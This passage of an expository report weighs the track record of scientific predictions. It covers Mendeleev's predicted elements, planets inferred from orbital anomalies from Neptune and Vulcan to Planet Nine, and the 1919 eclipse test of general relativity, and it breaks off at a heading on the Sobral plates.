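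Mendeleev continued the pattern anyway, which left a long stretch of blanks after cerium. He assigned some of these to heavier relatives of known elements, such as eka-molybdenum and eka-niobium. But the actual heavier relatives of molybdenum and niobium are tungsten and tantalum, which were already in his table after the gap. The unnamed inert gas heavier than xenon was also in this stretch.

Stewart matches eka-molybdenum, eka-niobium, eka-cadmium, eka-iodine and eka-caesium to rare earths of roughly the predicted weights, such as cerium at 140. He doesn't count these predictions as successes, because the rare earths' chemistry is quite different from what the names imply.

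The mistake was hard to avoid in 1869, when chemists knew only a few rare earths and mistook a mixture of two, "didymium", for an element. It became easier to avoid as chemists published better tables. *The limits of Mendeleev's insight* (Stewart, 2019) points out that Henry Bassett published a table in 1892 with ten rare earths in a separate block, and Alfred Werner published one much like today's in 1905. Mendeleev's own table of 1904 still included only three of the 13 members of the series that chemists had identified. He had given up research on the table in the early 1870s and turned to the physics of gases, hoping to find the ether.

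### Elements lighter than hydrogen

Mendeleev did return to the periodic table because of the ether. In the 1890s William Ramsay and his colleagues discovered argon, helium and other gases that hardly react with anything. If such gases could go unnoticed in ordinary air, a still lighter one might fill all space. In a 1904 essay, Mendeleev proposed that the ether was such a gas, an element he called newtonium. He placed a second light gas, coronium, between newtonium and helium. Coronium was supposed to explain a green line in the light of the sun's corona, which physicists later traced to ionised iron.

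Both elements would be lighter than any known element, so Mendeleev could not average the atomic weights of their neighbours and had to extrapolate. For coronium he compared pairs of elements in the same column. Chlorine weighs 1.86 times as much as fluorine, sodium 3.28 times as much as lithium, and neon 4.98 times as much as helium. One step higher in the table, lithium weighs 6.97 times as much as hydrogen. Mendeleev judged that helium must weigh at least ten times as much as coronium, which gives coronium an atomic weight of at most 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4.

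For newtonium, Mendeleev had only the ratios between the atomic weights of successive inert gases, which are 1.56, 2.15 and 9.5. Lente reconstructs the calculation. The ratios rise by 0.59 and then by 7.35, so the rise grows by 6.76. If it grows by 6.76 again, the next rise is 14.11, and helium weighs 9.5 + 14.11, or about 23.6, times as much as newtonium. Dividing helium's atomic weight of 4 by 23.6 gives 0.17, which Mendeleev treated as an upper limit. Lente observes that the curve behind this arithmetic falls before it rises, which would have looked very odd on a graph but doesn't show in a table of differences.

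Mendeleev wrote that it seemed "impossible to deny" that elements lighter than hydrogen existed. Scerri and Worrall judge that he put as much effort into predicting their properties as he had put into his famous predictions of gallium, scandium and germanium.

### Keeping score

Lente's list gives a success rate of 42%, but other counts range from half to a perfect record. Stewart reports that Eric Scerri counted eight successes and seven failures in his 2007 book *The Periodic Table*. Scerri called this "a success rate of half", and in a comment below the Oxford University Press article he also counted nine discovered out of 18. Stewart keeps the eight successes but treats the five failures among the rare earths as "repetitions of a single mistake" and dismisses the ether and coronium as irrelevant, which in effect leaves eight successes and one failure.

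Two more counts cover only the predictions Mendeleev emphasised. Lente finds 29 blanks in an early version of the table. Only four of them carry an atomic weight (44, 68, 72 and 100), and later discoveries filled all four. Mendeleev's main paper of 1871 describes three elements in detail and names six others as especially interesting. Chemists and physicists found four of those six, but not eka-niobium or eka-caesium.

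| Counting rule | Found | Counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook version | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Blanks with an atomic weight in the early table | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Stewart | 8 | 9 | 89% |
| Elements singled out in the 1871 paper | 7 | 9 | 78% |
| Scerri's scorecard | 8 | 15 | 53% |
| Lente's list | 10 | 24 | 42% |

Stewart's rule is reasonable because five errors that follow from one false assumption are not five independent signs that the method was bad. Lente also concedes that counting them separately may be unfair. But Stewart merges only the failures, and the successes share causes too. The predictions of gallium and germanium came from the same averaging in the same corner of the table, and eka-manganese and tri-manganese were two blanks in one column. If we merged both successes and failures that share a cause, too few cases would remain to calculate a rate. The rule also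 suits only one kind of question, since it counts the five errors as one even though a chemist who had looked for each of the five elements would have wasted five searches.

Setting aside the ether and coronium is harder to justify. Stewart says that Mendeleev's reasoning did not connect them to the properties of any known element, but Mendeleev presented them as consequences of the same periodic law. Excluding predictions that rest on extrapolation might be fair, provided the rule also applies to successes. Stewart admits that the predictions of francium and protactinium, which lie beyond the rare earths that Mendeleev had misunderstood, involved "a certain amount of luck", but he still counts both as successes.

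Lente's list errs in the opposite direction because it counts jottings and firm claims alike. According to Scerri and Worrall, the weights 8 and 22 appear only as question marks in an unpublished draft, and Mendeleev left them out of his 1869 and 1871 papers. Without these two, ten of the remaining 22 predictions were successful, or 45%.

Lente marks the unnamed elements of atomic weight 20 and 36 as never found. Yet neon, at 20.2, fills the gap between fluorine and sodium where 20 falls, and argon, at 39.9, fills the gap between chlorine and potassium where 36 falls. Mendeleev might therefore deserve credit for them.

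Atomic weight alone is a poor test, however. The 92 elements up to uranium are on average only about 2.6 units apart, so almost any number is close to the weight of some element. By that standard, eka-molybdenum would also count as a success, because cerium's atomic weight is 140. A fair test also requires the right chemistry, and Mendeleev does not seem to have expected inert gases. When Lord Rayleigh and Ramsay announced argon in 1895, Mendeleev suggested that it was really nitrogen with three atoms to the molecule. Ramsay has a better claim to having predicted neon. By 1897 the periodic table had a place for the inert gases, and he used it that year to argue that a gas of atomic weight 20 was missing. He and Morris Travers found it the next year.

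Lente's verdict on 20 and 36 therefore looks right, but he is more generous to astatine and actinium, which he counts as successes although his list gives no predicted name or weight for either. A blank's position in the table does at least imply a chemical family, unlike a bare number. If we reject astatine and actinium as too vague, the score falls to eight out of 22, or 36%. If we accept them and also credit Mendeleev with neon and argon, it rises to 12 out of 24.

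Detailed predictions deserve more weight than blank spaces in the table because they can be wrong in more ways. A blank in manganese's column succeeds if anyone finds a suitable element to fill it. Mendeleev's prediction of eka-silicon could have been wrong about its weight, its density or the composition of its oxide, so a match on all of these is unlikely to be luck. Detailed predictions also reveal errors, such as those in the melting points, that counting only the elements found would miss.

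Mendeleev devoted ten of the 68 pages in his 1871 paper to the elements now called gallium, scandium and germanium, years before anyone found them. The textbooks' focus on these three therefore isn't purely hindsight, since he had singled them out himself. This is the best defence of the usual story, but it doesn't excuse leaving out his other predictions. Some of his detailed predictions were also wrong, including the atomic weights he calculated for newtonium and coronium, which don't exist. His best predictions were for elements with well-known neighbours on several sides, and he did much worse where the table was sparse or ended.

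### Whether the predictions won chemists over

The textbook story also includes the claim that chemists took little notice of the table until the new elements were discovered. *Discovery of Three Elements Predicted by Mendeleev's Table* (2021) still says in its abstract that the three discoveries served to "decisively change" scientific opinion. The philosophers Patrick Maher and Peter Lipton used the case to argue that predicting new facts supports a theory more than *accommodation* (accounting for known facts). In Lipton's words, "Sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions." Both cited the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society awarded to Mendeleev in 1882, after the discovery of gallium and scandium.

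Scerri and Worrall found that the medal citation praises the "marvellous regularity" in the properties of elements already known and does not mention any new ones. Mendeleev shared the medal with Lothar Meyer, who had published a very similar table but, by their account, had predicted no new elements. They add that de Boisbaudran discovered gallium without knowing of the prediction. He could have found it in 1868, before the table existed, and they see no reason why it would then have supported the table any less.

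The historian Stephen Brush searched the journals and textbooks of the period for evidence and concluded in 1996 that the periodic law had attracted little attention until chemists began to find the missing elements. But he ranked successful predictions only third among chemists' reasons for accepting the law. The first was the fit between the properties and atomic weights of known elements, and the second was Mendeleev's corrections to accepted atomic weights. Brush reconciled these findings by suggesting that one predicted element counted for more than one known element, though "not thirty-one times as much". That figure comes from Maher, who compared two successful predictions with the 62 elements already known in his version of the argument.

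Scerri and Worrall doubt that Brush's figures support even this. Brush examined 244 chemistry textbooks from 1871 to 1890. Of the 76 that mention the periodic law, only 43 mention the successful predictions. Of 197 journal articles that mention the law, 132 do not mention the predictions. Scerri and Worrall think it strange that authors would leave out the predictions that had supposedly convinced them.

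Their inference from silence is weak, however, because an author who explains the periodic law to students has no particular need to say why chemists believe it. Mentions of the predictions also became more common over time, and 24 of the 32 textbooks from 1886 to 1890 that discuss the law include them. The rise in attention after 1875 doesn't prove Brush's case either, since a new element gave authors another reason to write about the table whether or not it had changed their minds.

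The inert gases are better evidence that accommodation could impress chemists. Argon's atomic weight of about 40 fitted no gap in the table, and Rayleigh and Ramsay publicly questioned whether the periodic classification was complete. Chemists solved the problem by adding a new group between the halogens (fluorine, chlorine and their relatives) and the alkali metals (lithium, sodium and theirs). All the new gases fitted into this one column without disturbing the pattern elsewhere, which made the group more than a convenient fix, although argon remained slightly heavier than potassium, the next element. Mendeleev had predicted none of this, yet he called it a "glorious confirmation" of his law.

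Samuel Schindler has defended the importance of prediction. In a 2007 preprint, *The Heuristic Account and the Periodic Table*, he criticised Scerri and Worrall's case study and Worrall's general view that a known fact can fully support a theory that was built without using it. A published reply followed in 2008. In his 2013 paper, Schindler concedes that the Davy Medal doesn't help his side and calls the citation counts "at best equivocal". He relies instead on Mendeleev's corrections to accepted atomic weights, which Brush had named "contrapredictions".

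Chemists gave uranium an atomic weight of 120, which would have put it among elements it didn't resemble. Mendeleev doubled it to 240, close to the modern 238. He also reduced beryllium's weight from about 14 to 9.4, and later measurements agreed with him. Schindler argues that these corrections should count as predictions, because nobody knew beforehand how new measurements would turn out. Mendeleev considered the beryllium correction as important to the history of the periodic law as the discovery of scandium. Scerri and Worrall accept that the corrections counted as much as the new elements, so part of the dispute is over what to call a prediction.

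Schindler reports that most of Mendeleev's corrections to atomic weights were right when he made them by revising an element's valence (its combining power), as with uranium and beryllium, but most were wrong when they required new measurements of the proportions in which an element combines. The best-known error is tellurium, which Mendeleev lowered from 128 to 125 to place it before iodine (127), although tellurium is heavier. Schindler's argument also depends heavily on Mendeleev's own account of why chemists accepted his law, and Mendeleev had an interest in stressing his foresight.

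In 1881, after two of Mendeleev's predictions had come true, the French chemist Adolphe Wurtz called the table a "powerful generalisation" but warned that future elements might not have the weights Mendeleev had assigned to them. Cobalt and nickel have almost the same atomic weight, and Wurtz pointed out that if chemists had not known of cobalt, the table would never have led them to it.

Neither Wurtz nor anyone else at the time could weigh the successes against the failures, because the predictions that later failed were still pending. Chemists could be certain that most of them were wrong only after 1913, when Henry Moseley's X-ray measurements gave each element a whole number and showed how many places the table had. Lente notes that the evidence for the table was overwhelming by then. Textbooks that report three correct predictions out of three are giving the count as of 1886.

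## Neptune, Vulcan and other planets inferred from orbits

Since the 1840s, astronomers have inferred unseen bodies from their gravitational pull on known ones. They can calculate this pull using Newton's law, whereas Mendeleev had to estimate the properties of missing elements from their neighbours in his table. Neptune is the most famous result. Le Verrier, who predicted it, later used the same method to predict Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

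### Working backwards from an orbit

Astronomers calculate a planet's expected position from the pull of the sun and the known planets, then subtract it from the observed position. If the differences, or residuals, are larger than the errors of measurement, something is wrong with the calculation or the data. They then assume there is an unseen planet, calculate its pull on the known one, and adjust its mass and orbit to make the residuals as small as possible. The resulting orbit shows where to point a telescope.

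By the 1840s, Uranus had been straying from its calculated path for decades. Astronomers had recorded it 17 times as a star before William Herschel discovered it in 1781, and Alexis Bouvard could not fit one orbit to both the old and the new observations. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes the explanations astronomers tried. Bouvard blamed the old observations, but Uranus soon departed from his tables again. A collision with a comet, a resisting medium and a heavy moon didn't fit the data either. *Towards Strong AI* (2024), a paper on scientific creativity, lists three possibilities: gravity works differently so far from the sun, the observations are wrong, or an unseen body is pulling on Uranus. Each kind of explanation has since proved correct for at least one anomaly.

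Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law, so he looked for an unseen body. The calculation has seven unknowns. Three are the new planet's mass, its period and the date when Uranus passed it. The other four describe the path Uranus would follow if left alone, which nobody had ever observed. In addition, a heavy planet far away pulls about as hard as a lighter one nearby. To get started, Le Verrier took the distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets:

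distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

The distance is in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the earth to the sun. n is 0 for Venus and goes up by one for each planet after it, with n = 3 assigned to the asteroids. For Uranus (n = 6) the rule gives 19.6, close to the true 19.2. For the next planet it gives 38.8, and Le Verrier began with 38. The rule doesn't follow from Newton's theory, and Neptune turned out not to fit it.

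### One night in Berlin

On 1 June 1846, Le Verrier told the French Academy of Sciences that the planet later named Neptune would be within about 10° of longitude 325° at the start of 1847. His audience approved, but hardly anyone looked for the planet. He presented a refined orbit on 31 August, and on 18 September he wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory. In the letter, which *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021) reproduces, he gave the planet's mass as 1/9300 of the sun's.

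The letter arrived on 23 September, and Galle began searching that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. They looked for a small disc and didn't find one. D'Arrest then suggested using a new star chart. Galle read out the positions of stars while d'Arrest checked them against it. Around midnight they came to one that was not on the chart, and by the next night it had moved.

Le Verrier predicted a longitude of 325°58′ for Neptune, and the true longitude was 326°57′, a difference of 59 arcminutes, or just under a degree. According to *Game of Orbits* (2018), Le Verrier later put the error at about 52 arcminutes. Both figures are less than twice the width of the full moon. In one passage, Krajnović mistakenly puts the planet "just under one minute of arc" from the prediction, which makes the prediction seem about sixty times more accurate than it was.

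George Airy, the British Astronomer Royal, wrote that in the whole history of astronomy "there is nothing comparable to this". British astronomers then claimed that John Couch Adams, a young mathematician at Cambridge, had made the prediction first. A note that Adams supposedly left at Greenwich in October 1845 gives a position less than two degrees from the true one. But Adams published nothing before the discovery, and Krajnović reports that his other predictions were much worse and varied by more than 20 degrees. Those predictions misdirected James Challis, who had been searching at Cambridge since July and recorded Neptune on 4 and 12 August without recognising it. Judging Adams only by his best prediction is a form of survivorship bias because it ignores the less accurate ones.

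### Peirce's "happy accident"

In 1847 Sears Cook Walker, at the US Naval Observatory, realised that a French astronomer had recorded Neptune as a star in May 1795. With observations 50 years apart, he could calculate its orbit properly, and it was not the orbit that Le Verrier or Adams had predicted:

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the sun (AU) | 36.2 | 37.3 | 30.1 |
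| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (fraction of the sun's) | 1/9,300 | 1/6,700 | 1/19,400 |

Le Verrier had predicted a planet 20% farther from the Sun than Neptune and twice as heavy. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce said that Neptune "is not the planet to which geometrical analysis had directed the telescope", and called its discovery "a happy accident".

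Peirce's argument was based on the planets' orbital periods. Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the sun, and Le Verrier's planet would complete about two orbits for every five of Uranus. When two periods are close to such a simple ratio, the planets keep lining up in the same places and their effects on each other build up. Le Verrier hadn't allowed for this. Neptune's period is close to twice that of Uranus, so it disturbs Uranus in a different pattern. Peirce at first concluded that Neptune was not the cause of the residuals, but he changed his mind after working out Neptune's mass from the orbit of its moon Triton. Neptune did explain the motion of Uranus, including an observation from 1690 that Le Verrier and Adams had both struggled to fit.

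The main reply to Peirce is that the planet's average distance from the sun matters less than where it was when it was disturbing Uranus. Le Verrier's predicted orbit was elongated, and at the time of the discovery it put the planet about 33 AU from the sun, not far from Neptune's true distance of 30. The errors in mass and distance also partly cancelled. A planet at 33 AU is about 14 AU outside the orbit of Uranus, and Neptune is about 11 AU outside it. The extra distance reduces the pull to (11 ÷ 14)², or about 62%, of its strength at Neptune's distance, so a planet with twice Neptune's mass would pull only about 1.2 times as hard at closest approach.

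Neptune's direction was easier to find than its distance. Neptune pulled Uranus forward until Uranus overtook it in 1822, and then held it back, so the date of that change can be used to work out roughly where Neptune was. Le Verrier's prediction would not have stayed accurate for long, because his planet would move an average of 1.66° a year and Neptune moves 2.18°. The predicted position would therefore fall behind Neptune by about half a degree a year.

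Peirce was right that Neptune's orbit differed from the predicted one, but the discovery was not an accident, because the calculation led astronomers to the planet that was disturbing Uranus's orbit. The prediction was still a less complete success than Mendeleev's prediction of eka-silicon, whose atomic weight he predicted to within 1%.

### Vulcan

Le Verrier had studied Mercury before he turned to Uranus. He predicted Mercury's passage across the sun in May 1845 to within 18 seconds, while the Berlin tables were wrong by 77 seconds (Laskar 2017, *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*). By 1859 he had found that Mercury's orbit, an ellipse that slowly turns, was turning faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. He put the excess at 38 arcseconds per century. Later measurements raised it to 43, or about one degree every 8,400 years.

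Le Verrier attributed the anomaly in Mercury's motion to unseen matter, as he had with Uranus. This time the matter had to be a planet or a belt of smaller bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a French country doctor, then wrote to say he had seen a small dark object cross the sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him, believed him, and in January 1860 announced the discovery of the planet Vulcan. Lescarbault received the Legion of Honour.

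More reports of Vulcan crossing the sun followed. Astronomer Robert Kirshner's Scientific American article *Sometimes, What We "Know" Isn't Actually True* quotes the New York Times of September 1876: "Vulcan exists, and its existence can no longer be denied or ignored." A total eclipse offered another test, because a planet close to the sun should become visible when the moon blocks the glare. During the 1878 eclipse, James Craig Watson, director of the University of Michigan's observatory, saw something near the sun that was not on his chart. He later built an underground telescope to look for Vulcan in the daytime, but never saw the object again.

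Kirshner points out that the case for Vulcan looked like science working as it should, with a prediction, a sighting and then a second kind of sighting. But nobody could repeat the observations. Astronomers began to photograph eclipses, which let them study the sky near the sun for longer than the few minutes of totality, and none of the photographs showed Vulcan. Belief in the planet faded, though no single observation had refuted its existence.

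In 1915, four years before the famous eclipse test of his theory, Einstein explained the discrepancy. In general relativity, an orbit turns a little even without other planets:

extra turn per orbit = 6πGM ÷ (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the sun, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the sun and e the eccentricity of its orbit. For Mercury the result is about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds per century. Every quantity in the formula was already known, whereas Le Verrier could choose a mass and distance for Vulcan to fit Mercury's observed motion.

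### Companion stars and Planet X

The method also succeeded with stars. In 1844, two years before the discovery of Neptune, Friedrich Bessel noticed that the bright stars Sirius and Procyon move across the sky along slightly wavy lines, and concluded that each was orbiting with a companion too faint to see. The telescope maker Alvan Graham Clark saw Sirius's companion by chance in 1862 while testing a new lens, and it is heavy enough to cause the wobble. John Schaeberle found Procyon's companion in 1896.

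Percival Lowell, who had founded an observatory in Arizona, believed that Neptune's gravity left small irregularities in the motion of Uranus unexplained. In 1915 he published a calculation of the "Planet X" responsible, which he thought had about seven times the mass of Earth. He died the next year. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, examining photographs of the sky at Lowell's observatory, found Pluto about six degrees from one of Lowell's predicted positions.

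Pluto's discovery looked like a repeat of Neptune's until 1978, when the discovery of Pluto's moon Charon allowed astronomers to calculate Pluto's mass. It is about 0.2% of the earth's, roughly 1/3,000 of the mass Lowell had predicted and far too little to disturb Uranus noticeably. Uranus's observed positions still differed from its predicted ones, so Robert Harrington led another search at the Naval Observatory in the 1980s, but he found no planet. *The Mass, Orbit and Location of Planet Nine Derived from Classical Astrophysics* (2026) relates that he also used the Pioneer 10 and 11 probes. After Voyager 2 passed Neptune in 1989, astronomers corrected their value for Neptune's mass, and in 1993 Myles Standish showed that the correction removed the discrepancies.

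William H. Pickering, another American astronomer, proposed far more planets than Lowell. Between 1908 and 1932 he predicted seven, which he labelled O to U, and none of them exists as he described it. He relied on graphs of planetary residuals and on patterns in the orbits of comets, and he revised some of his predictions repeatedly. He estimated that Planet Q was 20,000 times as heavy as the earth, or more than 60 times as heavy as Jupiter.

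### Planet Nine

The best-known current prediction also relies on a pattern in many orbits. In 2016 Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown, of the California Institute of Technology, studied six icy bodies far beyond Neptune whose long, tilted orbits seemed to line up. They proposed that a planet about ten times as massive as Earth kept the orbits aligned. According to La Opinión's *Por qué los científicos creen que están cerca de resolver el misterio* (2026), they estimated that its average distance from the Sun was 20 times Neptune's, so one orbit could take up to 20,000 years. Brown told the BBC that without the planet, many strange observations would have no explanation.

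The alignment may not be real, because the known objects, like famous predictions, are a selected sample. Astronomers see such objects only when they come fairly close to the sun, and only in the parts of the sky they have searched. Surveys that looked in only a few directions could make the objects appear clustered even if the whole population is not.

Siraj, Chyba and Tremaine (2026), in *Measuring Apsidal Clustering*, found a way to reduce this problem. If astronomers know an object's position and the size, shape and plane of its orbit, only two orientations are possible, one if the object is approaching the sun and one if it is moving away. A survey would be about equally likely to spot the object either way, so comparing only these two orientations for each object removes the effect of where the surveys looked.

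With this method, the clustering among 21 objects was 2.7 standard deviations from what chance would produce. Adding four more objects reduced this to 1.9, and two of the four caused nearly all of the drop. The cluster could also point anywhere in about half of the sky. Siraj and colleagues conclude that the maps astronomers have used to search for the planet are too narrow.

Simulations of 2017 OF201, one of the two awkward objects, also count against some versions of Planet Nine. *Discovery of a dwarf planet candidate in an extremely wide orbit* (2025) reports that the planet would throw the object out of the solar system in 56% or 64% of runs, depending on the orbit assumed for the planet. This doesn't refute those versions, since the object survives in more than a third of the runs. There is also newer evidence for Planet Nine. *Has Kronos devoured Planet Nine and its epigones?* (2026)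 cites work by Batygin and colleagues in 2024 on objects that come inside Neptune's orbit, and uses something like Le Verrier's method to calculate how the planet would disturb Saturn.

Nobody has seen Planet Nine. Moving a planet from Neptune's distance to ten times as far would make it look about 10,000 times fainter, because sunlight weakens on the way out and again on the way back. The planet's own heat travels only one way and would weaken by a factor of 100, so some astronomers search in infrared light. The News International's *First possible evidence of Planet Nine found in infrared data* describes a comparison of two surveys made 23 years apart. Software picked out 13 pairs of sources that might each be one moving planet. One pair passed a manual check but has not been confirmed as a planet.

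The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has a better chance of settling the matter. *Astronomers found a mysterious object beyond Neptune* dates the start of its ten-year survey to June 2026. *2026 ED138* (Holman, Jurić and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,440 previously unknown objects beyond Neptune in the observatory's early data. The largest, 2026 ED138, may be a dwarf planet. It is not direct evidence for or against Planet Nine, according to Vanguardia's *Un nuevo planeta enano es detectado más allá de Plutón. Posiblemente*. Its average distance from the sun is 43 AU, while the supposed clustering begins at about 160 AU.

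The discovery of 2026 ED138 shows how little past searches have ruled out. Skilled amateurs could have seen it with their own telescopes, but earlier surveys missed it because it lies far south, near the crowded star fields of the Milky Way. In November 2026, Taylor, Fonseca and Glaser still treated Planet Nine as a hypothesis in *Constraining Planet Nine with Pulsar Timing*. They proposed looking for its effect on the solar system's centre of mass, which would slightly shift the apparent arrival times of the regular pulses from distant stars called pulsars.

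*Measuring the Mean Plane of the Distant Kuiper Belt* (2025) proposes another planet, "Planet Y", inferred from a warp in the belt of icy bodies beyond Neptune. The Rubin Observatory could probably detect the planet if it lies in the part of the sky its survey covers.

### The tally

In the table below, "accidental" means that the search turned up a real object that could not have caused the supposed effect.

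| Prediction | Made by | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion of Sirius | Bessel, 1844 | Seen in 1862 | Confirmed |
| Companion of Procyon | Bessel, 1844 | Seen in 1896 | Confirmed |
| Neptune | Le Verrier, 1846 | Found within a degree; mass and orbit wrong | Confirmed |
| Vulcan | Le Verrier, 1859 | Relativity explained Mercury's orbit | Failed |
| Planets O to U (seven) | Pickering, 1908–1932 | No matching planets found | Failed |
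| Planet X | Lowell, 1915 | Search found Pluto, which is far too light | Accidental |
| A later Planet X | Harrington, 1980s | Residuals disappeared | Failed |
| Planet Nine | Batygin and Brown, 2016 | Evidence disputed | Pending |
| Planet Y | *Measuring the Mean Plane of the Distant Kuiper Belt*, 2025 | Not yet tested | Pending |

Three of 13 predictions came true, or 23%, if the two pending cases are left out and Lowell's planet counts as a miss. If Pickering's seven planets count as one failure instead of seven, the rate rises to three of seven, or 43%. If they count separately but the companion stars are left out, it falls to one of 11, or 9%.

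The list also omits both failures and successes. David Peck Todd and George Forbes proposed planets beyond Neptune before Lowell did, and they were wrong too. Astronomers have since detected many companions of stars, including planets, from the stars' wobble. Inferring unseen bodies from motion works very well when the motion is large compared with the errors and astronomers can watch it repeat. Lowell was trying to explain residuals of a few arcseconds, whereas those that led to Neptune were 50 to 100 arcseconds.

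Popular accounts nearly always include Neptune and the night it was found in Berlin, but often leave out the errors in its predicted mass and orbit. Vulcan appears mainly as the mistake that Einstein corrected. Pluto is famous as a discovery but not as a failed prediction, and few readers outside astronomy will have heard of the planets Pickering predicted. A reader who knows only of Neptune, Pluto and Vulcan, and counts Pluto as a success, would think the method had worked two times out of three.

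Scientific American's article is better than most because it makes Vulcan its main subject, although it doesn't mention Lowell or Pickering. Kirshner also applies the lesson of Vulcan to dark matter, which astronomers infer from the speed of stars. He thinks dark matter probably exists and that physicists are looking in the wrong place or the wrong way, but he asks whether it might be "today's Vulcan" and the real answer a new theory of gravity. By this report's criteria, dark matter is still pending, although Appell lists it as a success.

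## The 1919 eclipse

General relativity, which explained Mercury's orbit without Vulcan, also implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight passing close to it. Nobody had observed this bending, so it was a theory-driven prediction. On 29 May 1919, British astronomers photographed stars near the sun during a total solar eclipse, from Brazil and from an island off West Africa. In November they announced that Einstein was right, and he became world famous. Since 1980, many writers have claimed that the astronomers got the answer they wanted by discarding one of their three sets of data.

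### Einstein's two predictions

Einstein predicted the bending twice and got two different numbers. In 1911, before he had finished general relativity, he argued from the equivalence principle (all masses fall at the same rate in a gravitational field) that light must fall as well. For a ray that just grazes the edge of the sun, he found:

deflection in 1911 = 2GM ÷ (c²R)

Here G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the mass and radius of the sun, and c is the speed of light. The result is 0.87 arcseconds, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Einstein's own figure was 0.83, because he used less accurate constants. In November 1915 he repeated the calculation with the finished theory, in which the sun also curves the space around it. The curvature bends the light by the same amount again, which doubles the prediction:

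deflection in 1915 = 4GM ÷ (c²R) = 1.75 arcseconds

The deflection is half as large for light that passes at twice the distance from the sun's centre.

Newton's theory doesn't settle whether gravity acts on light. If light falls like ordinary matter, the deflection is 0.87 arcseconds, and if gravity doesn't affect light, it is zero. Johann von Soldner had published a value close to 0.87 in 1804, but physicists no longer knew his work by 1919. Arthur Eddington, the Cambridge astronomer who championed relativity in Britain, called 0.87 the Newtonian value. This made the test sound like a contest between Einstein and Newton, although Einstein himself had earlier predicted about the same value.

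The philosophers Earman and Glymour (1980), in *Relativity and Eclipses*, count at least four expeditions that set out to measure the bending of starlight before 1919. Charles Perrine, of the Argentine National Observatory, went to Brazil for the eclipse of October 1912, but rain kept his party from observing it. Erwin Freundlich travelled from Berlin to Russia for the eclipse of August 1914, but the Russians interned him as an enemy alien when war broke out. William Wallace Campbell led a team from the Lick Observatory in California to Russia for the same eclipse, but clouds blocked their view.

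With a clear sky and good photographs, either expedition would have found a deflection of about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the 0.87 that Einstein then predicted. The result would have confirmed that light bends but contradicted his figure. He might still have arrived at 1.75 in 1915, but he would have been explaining a known result, as he did with Mercury's orbit, rather than predicting a new one. Kennefick (2009) remarks in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* that the early failures were perhaps fortunate. The 0.87 figure rarely counts against Einstein because he replaced it before anyone had tested it.

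Poor photographs might have appeared to confirm the wrong prediction, as nearly happened in 1918. Lick's instruments were still on their way back from Russia, so Heber Curtis photographed that year's eclipse in Washington state with borrowed lenses. He compared the displacements of stars near the sun with those of stars farther out. The displacements should have differed by 0.15 arcseconds on Einstein's new prediction or 0.08 on his old one, and Curtis measured a difference of 0.05. In July 1919, before the British had announced any results, Campbell told the Royal Astronomical Society that Curtis's result ruled out the larger deflection.

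Curtis later drafted a paper giving an average deflection of 0.74 arcseconds at the sun's edge, based partly on plates that Lick astronomers had taken in 1900 to look for Vulcan. But his figures from the 1918 plates ranged from 0.22 to 1.76. Campbell found distorted star images and many arithmetic errors, and he never published the results. Curtis, who expected physicists to discard Einstein's theory within ten years, had wanted to publish them as indecisive. Earman and Glymour write that a great success can obscure many failures.

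### Measuring the shift

The 1919 eclipse was an unusually good opportunity because, as the Astronomer Royal Frank Dyson pointed out in 1917, the sun would be in front of the Hyades, a cluster with several bright stars. Astronomers would photograph these stars during the eclipse and again at night, when the sun was in another part of the sky. They would clamp the glass plates together and measure how far each star's image had shifted. On plates from their longest telescope, which had a focal length of 19 feet, a shift of 1.75 arcseconds is about 0.05 millimetres.

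A change in the telescope's magnification can look like the bending of light, because it too moves the stars outwards. In simplified form:

outward shift = α ÷ r + s × r

Here r is the star's apparent distance from the sun's centre in solar radii, α is the deflection at the sun's edge and s is the change of scale. The shift in a star's apparent position due to gravity decreases with r, while the shift due to a change of scale increases, so astronomers can separate the two effects if they have enough stars at different distances.

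The full calculation also allows for plates that are off-centre or slightly rotated, and has six unknown constants as well as α. Each star provides two measurements, one in each direction across the plate, so seven stars give 14 equations for seven unknowns. With fewer stars, astronomers can work out the change of scale from "check plates", photographs of a different part of the sky taken at both sites. This works only if the telescope's scale stayed the same between the check plates and the eclipse.

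### Three sets of plates

Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson, of the Greenwich observatory, went to Sobral in northern Brazil. Their main instrument was an astrographic telescope, designed to photograph a wide area of sky, and they took a telescope with a four-inch lens as a backup. Eddington and the clockmaker Edwin Cottingham took another astrographic telescope to the island of Principe. All three telescopes lay flat, and mirrors driven by clockwork reflected starlight into them.

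The sky over Sobral was mostly clear, and the Greenwich astronomers photographed the same stars from there again in July. On Principe, cloud spoiled all but two of the 16 plates. The table uses figures from Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, who repeated the calculations from the published measurements:

| Telescope | Usable plates | Stars per plate | Deflection at the sun's edge (arcseconds) | Standard deviation |
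|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, four-inch | 7 | 7 | 1.98 | 0.18 |
| Principe, astrographic | 2 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.45 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 7 to 12 | 0.93 or 1.52 | None given |

The four-inch result is 1.3 standard deviations above Einstein's value and 6.2 above the Newtonian one. Principe's result is also closer to Einstein's value, but it is only 1.6 standard deviations from the Newtonian one, so it would have been weak evidence on its own. The case for Einstein therefore depended mainly on the four-inch, which was the backup telescope.

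### Why Dyson set one set aside

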